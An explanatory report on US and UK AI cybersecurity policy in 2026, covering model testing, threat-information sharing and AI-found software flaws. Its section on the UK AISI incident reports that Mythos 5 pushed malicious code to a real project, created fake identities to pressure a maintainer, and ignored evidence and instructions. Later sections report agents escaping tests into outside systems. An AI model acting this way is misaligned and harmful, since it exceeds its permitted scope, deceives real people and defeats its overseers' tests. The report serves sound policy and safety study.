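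The order provides for access only to models that are already covered, yet the NSA director presumably needs some access to a model to decide whether it is covered. The detailed framework may address this, but the government has not published it. In August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

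The NSA's ambitions go beyond the order. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month that the agency wanted access to all models, without limiting this to those best at hacking. He did not name any company that had supplied an unreleased model, and Defense One pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the new programme was fully running. The NSA also wants models for its own work. It has reportedly used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The agency may therefore later use a model that a developer gives it to test.

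The White House has told developers that the programme excludes open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. UK AISI found in 2026 that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, an ability that makes a closed model "covered" could appear in an open model within about half a year, without that model going through the procedure.

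### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

Testers can cause harm themselves. In late July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where AI agents attempt hacking challenges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than Mythos Preview, and made up about a fifth of its 43 runs. The tenth involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, then created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused.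 UK AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but concluded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The behaviour started on 25 July. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and ended every run within an hour. The team found the transfers through general network monitoring, because the institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked.

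UK AISI accepted part of the blame, writing that its "design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat going out of bounds as the only way to solve the task, but agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave outside systems alone. The institute also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

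The institute had some warning. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes, which are sealed test environments, had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity despite countermeasures. Its July report on cheating, published a week before the alarm, described an attempt that could have succeeded if the institute's systems had been less secure.

Outside experts judged the institute differently but agreed that it should have monitored the experiment. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of the testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment reasonable practice but thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Companies have made comparable mistakes;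 Martin noted that earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had been connected to the internet by accident.

UK AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access in a test. It is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen and extra checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. It also worked with GitHub, which hosts the software project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted.

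Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, in a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By October it was also blaming its model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that the testers had disabled safeguards which its general-release models carry. But the company called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). When Anthropic investigated similar incidents in its own tests, it had found that Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was reckless, meaning willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

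UK AISI reached much the same view of Mythos 5. It summarised its investigation in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues give the details in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The institute and Anthropic exchanged findings, and a few researchers on each side read the unredacted records.

The researchers recreated the moment before the attack on the software project, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still went ahead in every sample. Yet when asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it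 went ahead in 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues call this behaviour "motivated reasoning", because the model's invalid arguments always supported continuing the task. They say they know too little about the model's training to be sure of the cause.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was unique to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's newer models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, including Mythos 5.1, which was released without British testing.

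XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models did better. Better training could explain the improvement, as could greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues would not confidently attribute it to training, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that the exercise was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, a clean result before release is weak evidence of how it will behave with customers.

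GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated during ordinary use.

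## How do developers and agencies share news of attacks and incidents?

Tests before release can't catch every danger, so developers and agencies also need to hear quickly about attacks and accidents. In many American industries, firms warn each other through their sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Banks, hospitals, electricity companies and IT firms each have one, but AI developers don't yet have their own.

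### How an ISAC passes on a warning

Suppose a thief gets into a bank's network through a forged login page. The bank's security team sends its information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) the address of the page, a digital fingerprint of any malicious file involved, and a description of what the thief did next. The ISAC's analysts compare this with other reports and warn the members, often in a form that security software can read. Another bank can then block the address before its staff visit it.

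The address and the fingerprint are indicators, which suggest that an attack is imminent, under way or over, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A good report also describes the attacker's methods, because attackers can change an address in minutes but find it harder to change their habits. According to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT industry's centre discusses such reports in a technical committee and special-interest groups, and exchanges them with other sectors through a national council.

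Members of an ISAC need to know what happened but seldom which company it happened to, so the ISAC can remove the reporting company's name before it circulates a warning. Similarly, the US government's own exchange needs a company's consent before it reveals the company's identity to other federal agencies, according to *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general. Removing the name would protect a frontier AI developer less well than a bank, because there are only about half a dozen such developers and the technical details of a report could easily reveal which one wrote it.

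The Traffic Light Protocol uses colour labels to show how far recipients may share a report. Red limits it to the people who received it. Amber lets them share it within their organisation and with clients who need it to protect themselves. Green allows sharing across the wider security community but not publication, and clear puts no limit on sharing. The scheme depends on trust, since an ISAC can expel a member who ignores a label but cannot get the information back.

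To share secret intelligence about threats to banks with the financial sector, one Treasury office has the department's intelligence analysts verify it, then rewrites it at an unclassified level, according to IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025). If rewriting would make a report useless, the recipient needs a clearance to read the original. CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, kept 1,991 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2024.

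### Results of the federal exchange

CISA started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. It is free and voluntary. Participants connect their computers to a government server, which sends out indicators automatically, along with defensive measures such as instructions for blocking an attack. The inspector general's figures show how unevenly people have used it:

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
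|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

One federal agency caused most of the collapse between 2020 and 2022. It had been supplying about 9 million items but stopped because of unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*. The recovery in 2024 also depended on one participant, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection for federal agencies. This was more than 4 million items in each, so everyone else together supplied at most 2.3 million.

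Participation did not recover in the same way. In 2024 AIS had 65% fewer users than in 2020, and DHS OIG blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit participants. Even the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024.

It is hard to say whether AIS has made anybody safer. The auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all of them private companies. The companies they interviewed found AIS useful, but those that answer such a request are probably more satisfied than those that ignore it. The number of items shared is also a poor measure of the benefit, because a million stale addresses may prevent less harm than one timely warning. An earlier audit, DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing*, found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of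 the information it sent out.

IC OIG, which combined reviews by the inspectors general of seven departments and offices, was more positive, finding that sharing had improved over 2023 and 2024, although barriers remained. But it mostly assessed whether agencies had followed the law, which is a weaker test than whether their warnings stopped attacks.

The case for industry-run centres rests largely on their reputation. IT-ISAC says people once thought ISACs were ineffective, but now their instinct is to set one up whenever information isn't getting through. IT-ISAC has an obvious interest in promoting ISACs, but companies in many sectors do continue to take part in them.

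### What the 2015 act protects

Lawyers are often wary of sharing. A company that reports a break-in might give customers evidence for a lawsuit, and competitors who exchange information might break antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing threat information in the ways it authorises, and from antitrust claims over the exchange. The reports are also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

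The act's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed for six weeks that autumn and again for a few days from 30 January 2026. The renewal that President Trump signed on 3 February covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to the legal commentary *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A further stopgap keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want them to last through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

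A long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support in both parties. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is blocking it because he wants the law to stop officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat has discussed Paul's amendment with him several times without result.

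The lapses offer a rough test of how much the legal protection matters. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that some companies said they would continue sharing without it, while others avoided the question. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

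The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) goes further and calls the legal obstacles a myth. It points out that the responsible agencies have said for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of security information does not violate antitrust law. It argues that companies hold back because government clearinghouses give them too little timely, useful information. AIS's record fits that criticism. But Daniel's remark suggests that legal certainty matters most to newcomers, and AI developers are new to this kind of exchange.

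The act also does not mention AI. It covers actions on or through a computer system that may harm the system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity without authorisation, and excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms. This makes distillation hard to classify. A competitor who uses stolen accounts is probably covered, but one who pays for ordinary accounts and asks millions of questions may only be breaking the terms of use. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that they would "absolutely" benefit from an update that includes distillation. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) see a similar gap for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. They want DHS to state explicitly that developers may discuss such attacks with each other.

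### Why a company may keep a useful report to itself

Even with perfect legal protection, a company might prefer to receive reports without sending any. In a hypothetical example, five developers each have a report about an attack. Sharing a report does the sender 3 units of harm, through legal risk, staff time and embarrassment, and gives each of the other four developers 2 units of benefit. The others gain 8 units in total, so the group is 5 units better off, but the sender is 3 units worse off.

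If all five share, each receives 8, loses 3 and ends up 5 ahead. Any one of them could do better by not sharing, because it would still receive 8 and lose nothing. If they all reason this way, nobody shares and everyone ends up with 0.

Suppose liability protection removes legal risk worth 2, so that a developer loses only 1 by sharing. A selfish developer would still keep quiet, but a small reward worth more than 1, such as an agency's help with cleaning up after the attack, would now be enough to make it share.

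Alternatively, the group could agree that only those who share receive. A developer that keeps quiet then gets nothing, while one that shares gets 2 from every other sharer. The table shows how much a developer gains or loses by sharing rather than keeping quiet:

| Other developers sharing | No change | Liability protection | Only sharers receive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
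| 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | +5 | +7 |

Under the rule alone, a developer benefits from sharing only if at least two others also share. If none of the five developers were sharing, none would start unless three agreed to start together. Adding liability protection would reduce that number to two. Protection does not persuade any developer by itself here, but it makes an exchange easier to start.

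In practice, an exchange that gives access only to members who contribute would have to judge what they send. Otherwise a company could keep its access by sending worthless reports, and the AIS figures show how easily one participant can inflate the total. The rule also excludes companies with nothing to report, including small ones whose weak defences may endanger their customers and partners. AIS instead gave its public collection to every participant who signed the terms of use, so it depended on voluntary contributions.

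### What AI developers share now

In spring 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in 2023. *The Zero-Day Monster*, by aicentral, cites a Bloomberg report on the arrangement and calls it the Forum's first operational use. Until then the Forum had dealt mainly with safety research and policy commitments.

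Distillation was a natural place for the three companies to start. They faced the same competitors, and admitting that somebody has copied your answers is less embarrassing than admitting a break-in to your servers. Each company also saw only part of the problem. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used roughly 24,000 fake accounts for 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so the pattern is easier to see when companies compare payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests.

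The distillation advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 named the same three firms and three more. Because it was public, every developer and cloud provider could use it without joining a group, but the accused firms could also read it and learn which warning signs to avoid. It was of little use as an early warning because it came about seven months after Anthropic's report, whereas a private exchange can circulate a suspicious network address the same day it is found.

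Developers also report on customers who use their models for attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent the next ten days closing accounts, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities, so the private warnings went out well before the public report. Such reports can be very informative, but each company decides which cases to publish, and outsiders rarely have the records to check them. OpenAI works with Microsoft to monitor attacks, which CSET cites as evidence that AI companies hold intelligence the government could use.

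No government agency takes part in the Forum's exchange. Banerjee and Aarne add that the exchange lacks the legal protection companies would need to share sensitive competitive information. CSET suggests that the Forum could become the agencies' point of contact, so that they wouldn't have to deal with each company separately. An agency could then share the threat intelligence offered in NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, by sending one warning to all the members.

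Other exchanges are planned or under way. Muncaster's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group associated with the chipmaker Nvidia, announced a Shared AI Findings Exchange in August 2026. The White House has also set up a group for sharing news of software flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Because several bodies cover related subjects, a developer may have to send the same report more than once, or may not know where to send it.

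### The planned AI-ISAC

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI ISAC, which DHS would lead together with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the center was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov/FCW, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). CISA's influence has since become less certain. In November the White House's AI task force did not include the agency, and experts said this could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

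Banerjee and Aarne object that the plan would serve the wrong members. The Action Plan refers to sharing information on AI threats "across US critical infrastructure sectors", which means organisations that use AI, such as power companies, banks and hospitals. It does not mention the companies that make the models. A hospital would learn that criminals were using AI to write convincing emails, but Anthropic might not be warned if a foreign intelligence service was trying to poison its training data.

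One proposal is an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, along with the large cloud providers and the NSA, FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The agencies would say which adversary was behind an attack and warn of operations in progress. The companies would report incidents and new methods of attack. The ISAC would also cover attacks on the training process, which ordinary ISACs rarely deal with.

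IT-ISAC doubts that AI needs a new centre. It argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has founded an ISAC for phishing. The government could already send intelligence on AI threats through the existing centres. This is a good argument against the plan as written, because a bank already gets its warnings from the banking ISAC and does not need another source. It is weaker against Banerjee and Aarne's proposal. Developers could join the IT industry's centre, but most of its members do not train frontier models and would have little to share about poisoned training data.

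There is some support for treating developers as a sector of their own. In August, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered a report that proposed adding AI to the official list of critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give the industry access to a range of federal services and tools. But the White House task force still seemed to focus on AI's users when it discussed reporting. On 12 November it considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

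A new centre would need legal protection for its meetings as well as its reports. An advisory council called CIPAC used to provide this protection for discussions between several companies and the government. At the start of February 2026, FDD wrote that companies still did not know whether CIPAC's successor, ANCHOR, would also provide it. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing only sixth in cost-effectiveness, despite its high importance.

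### Notice of two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that the intruder was one of its agents, which had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then warned that its models had also broken out of tests and gained access to other organisations' systems (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). OpenAI's disclosure may have prompted Anthropic to search its own records, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

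In a case like this, the victim can see the intruder's traffic on its own servers, while the developer has the record of what its agent did. Through an exchange, the victim could circulate the network addresses and account names the intruder had used, and each developer could search its logs for them. The victim would not need to suspect that an AI was involved. Neither existing arrangement was designed for this, since the Forum's exchange started with distillation and the Action Plan does not mention developers as members of the AI-ISAC.

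News of the second incident took even longer to reach the people affected, at least two months. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

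These dates do not show whether OpenAI was slow to discover the breach or slow to report it. If it discovered the breach late, it needed better monitoring (UK AISI, by comparison, noticed its own runaway agents after three days). If it knew early and waited, a reporting deadline would have helped more.

American law would not clearly have required a faster warning in either case. A 2022 law requires certain organisations to report cyber incidents they experience, according to the Congressional Research Service, but here other organisations experienced the incidents and the developer held much of the evidence. Sharing under the 2015 act is voluntary. The act protects a company from being sued for sharing a report, but not for the break-in the report describes.

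A developer whose own agent is at fault therefore has much more to lose by reporting the incident than one reporting an outside attacker. In the earlier example, it might lose 30 rather than 3 by sharing, and most of the benefit would go to a single victim. Limiting access to those who share reports would not help much either, because the operator of a health portal has few reports about AI agents to share.

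## How do defenders get early access to models that find software flaws?

Sharing incident reports helps people respond after a break-in, but it is better to fix the software before one happens. People who find a flaw in someone else's software therefore usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Hackers and software makers fought for years before settling on this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI models that find thousands of flaws are now straining it.

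### How hackers and software makers came to terms

In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a large share of the early internet. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC, which collected reports of flaws and passed them to the software's makers. Many people who sent reports heard nothing for months while the flaws stayed unfixed. From 1993 some of them posted everything they knew to a mailing list called Bugtraq. This approach, known as full disclosure, embarrassed makers into acting, but it gave attackers instructions before users had a fix.

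Some companies took legal action. In 2005, Cisco had workers cut a researcher's slides about its routers from the printed materials for the Black Hat conference, and went to court when he gave the talk anyway.

Publication deadlines brought the two sides together. In 2000 CERT/CC set a limit of 45 days, after which it would normally publish a flaw whether or not the software's maker had a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day limit in 2014, which became the usual one. Payments for reporting flaws, known as "bug bounties", also helped. Netscape began paying for reports of flaws in its browser in 1995, and by 2016 even the US Defense Department was paying hackers this way.

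Software makers gained a private warning and time to act on it. Researchers gained public credit, sometimes payment, and a smaller risk of a lawsuit. The deadline holds both sides to the agreement. A maker bears little of the harm when an intruder robs its customers, so without a deadline it could keep putting off the repair, and the researcher would have to stay silent or break the agreement. A 90-day deadline lets the researcher publish on day 91 without giving the maker grounds for complaint.

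Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws its models find. Its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the period as 90 days from discovery. If the maker releases a patch before then, the period is about 45 days from the release, so that users have time to install it.

### More flaws than people can fix

The convention suits a world in which finding a serious flaw takes an expert weeks. In early 2026 Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anybody may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had these results:

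| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them directly. More patches were on the way, since the 90 days had not run out. But Anthropic also blamed an overloaded system. Maintainers were already sorting through a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked the company to send its own more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a maintainer working on one flaw at a time can patch six in 90 days, but a single scan may find many more.

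Slower reporting gives attackers more time to find the same flaw with a similar model. Suppose the chance that one does is 2% a month. The risk over a normal three-month deadline is then about 6%. If cheaper and better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month risk is 49%. The danger continues after a patch is released, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong, then target everyone who hasn't updated.

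The repair figures had improved only a little by late summer. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the project began. Anthropic then counted 26,153 findings of all severities. It had reported fewer than 10% of them to maintainers, and the ledger marked 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Eighteen had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Even 421 would be only about a sixth of the findings the ledger listed as reported.

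The model also overrated the severity of the flaws it found. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but his figures come from Anthropic's ledger and anybody can repeat the count.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher about the May report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found "something fishy" in the data and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The disclosure convention is a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it doesn't excuse the discrepancy between the ledger and the dashboard. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests otherwise, though it only compares two Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found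 and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla could act quickly because it was repairing its own code. Anthropic's business customers likewise used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. None of them had to convince an outside maintainer that a flaw was real and then wait for that person to have time to fix it. This is the best argument for giving models directly to the organisations that maintain important software.

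### Who gets access, and on what terms

Anthropic chooses the members of Project Glasswing itself. The project started in April 2026 with about 50 partners, who used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software within weeks. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic chooses members by how much harm a successful attack on their code could do, and it estimated that for most partners such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners must also meet Anthropic's security requirements before they get the model.

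OpenAI objects to this kind of selection, writing in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It prefers to check who applicants are and then admit as many as possible. A request to find vulnerabilities "in my code" reads the same whether the code belongs to the user or to a victim, as *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes, so OpenAI's programme relies on evidence about the person. The programme began in February with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

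Members with basic approval meet fewer refusals from ordinary models. Those who prove that they work in security can apply for models that OpenAI has trained for that work. In August OpenAI put the two kinds of access under its Daybreak brand as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on a test made up of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, fulfilled 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. The Red tier's GPT-5.6-Cyber fulfilled 95.0%. Blue access hardly helps with such requests, but OpenAI recommends it for less dangerous tasks such as reviewing code and investigating break-ins.

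A model that complies with nearly every request is also the most attractive one to thieves, so OpenAI monitors members and makes them sign legal statements. Since September, it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key. According to its help pages, members may not share their access or test systems without the owner's permission.

By April, OpenAI's scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high- or critical-severity flaws. That figure covers the product's users in general, so it doesn't measure what early access achieved, and it isn't comparable with Anthropic's count for open-source software. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that had found 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and drafted a patch for each. Each flaw could let somebody with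 an ordinary account take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many organisations could afford a search at that price, as could many criminals if they had the model.

The third scheme belongs to the government. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, as the White House published it, gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and CISA. Its first task is to coordinate the search for flaws so several teams don't scan the same code. It is also supposed to confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The group the White House set up to share news of software flaws appears to be this clearinghouse or a part of it.

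The order sets no rules for choosing the clearinghouse's members and doesn't require it to publish how many flaws it gets fixed. It also doesn't specify who may see the list of unpatched flaws the clearinghouse would build up. A foreign intelligence service would badly want that list, and the NSA could use it for its own spying. Companies may therefore hesitate to report a flaw there before they have a fix. The events of that autumn still showed that someone needs to do the clearinghouse's job.

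### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In 2024, while fixing something else, its developers first noticed signs of a problem in how it handles memory. They could not find a way to exploit it, and every fix they considered risked breaking other software. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree and let the work stall for months. The Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of the developers, called the delay a "structural failure".

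On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for open-source software. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a way to run any program on a PHP server without logging in. Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. The PHP Foundation had already scanned the code with Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the August reports with making the danger clear. AI's main contribution was therefore to prove that a known weakness needed urgent repair, which then became the team's top priority.

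Three reports of the flaw in two weeks also suggest that an attacker might have found it easily, although the first two came from the same programme. The clearinghouse is responsible for coordinating such searches. Duplicate reports are a burden for a small team. Between July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

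The fix changed 390 files. OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections in the meantime, and the largest web hosts were to get the fix before everyone else. The developers planned to publish on Thursday 22 October, 72 days after the first report and within the usual 90 days.

The flaws stayed secret until 20 October. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, recounts that an anonymous post appeared on a technology forum that day, and that somebody leaked a screenshot of the attack tool, PHP2Shell. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and the PHP team brought the release forward by a day. Until the release, website owners had little to go on except rumours. The most widely repeated advice was to switch off a particular setting, but that helped only against a second, related flaw. Daubois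 saw no mention anywhere of the best temporary measure for the main one.

Cybersecurity agencies in Britain, the EU and the United States advised organisations that could not patch at once to consider going offline, and many did. The British government ordered dozens of official websites offline, according to *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (McElroy, 2026). *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊* (Alion, 2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation shut off some systems, making parts of Wikipedia temporarily unavailable, and that sites run by the Finnish government, Edinburgh's council and the Dutch cybersecurity centre also went down. Others were slower because they didn't know what software they ran. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the new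 version.

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on 17 October, three days before the leak and four before the patch, so the leak can't explain it. Either somebody inside the circle had let details slip earlier or an attacker had found the flaw independently. Widespread attempts began soon after the patch came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*), but by the end of the month there had been no wave of successful break-ins.

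The journalist Zack Whittaker concluded that coordinated disclosure had worked, but in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) he also put part of the outcome down to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit could have done great damage between 17 and 21 October. On 19 November PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The leak probably didn't cause the incomplete repair, since the developers had finished the main fix two days before the leak.

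OpenAI has since published a five-stage plan for disclosing flaws that AI finds. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026). This is sensible, because maintainers know which hosts and suppliers they need. But each additional company that prepares in advance both protects more users and adds a possible source of leaks.

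### Who misses out

A rural hospital can't pass Anthropic's test of harm to 100 million people, and it probably has no staff who can use OpenAI's most capable tools. It largely doesn't need access to either company's models, because it runs other people's software and benefits when Microsoft or the PHP team repairs a flaw. But it still has to install the patch, and the confusion in October shows how hard even that can be. Section 2(c) of the executive order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools and services, including the most capable models "where appropriate", though most of them would probably find a technician more useful than a model.

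More than 100 companies made a similar point in an open letter in August 2026. They urged the leading AI developers to give defenders of critical infrastructure money and training as well as access to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*. They also called on organisations to fix existing weaknesses in their own software and on governments to coordinate communication about threats. The signatories listed in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, large banks and dozens of security vendors, but no hospital, water company or electricity supplier.

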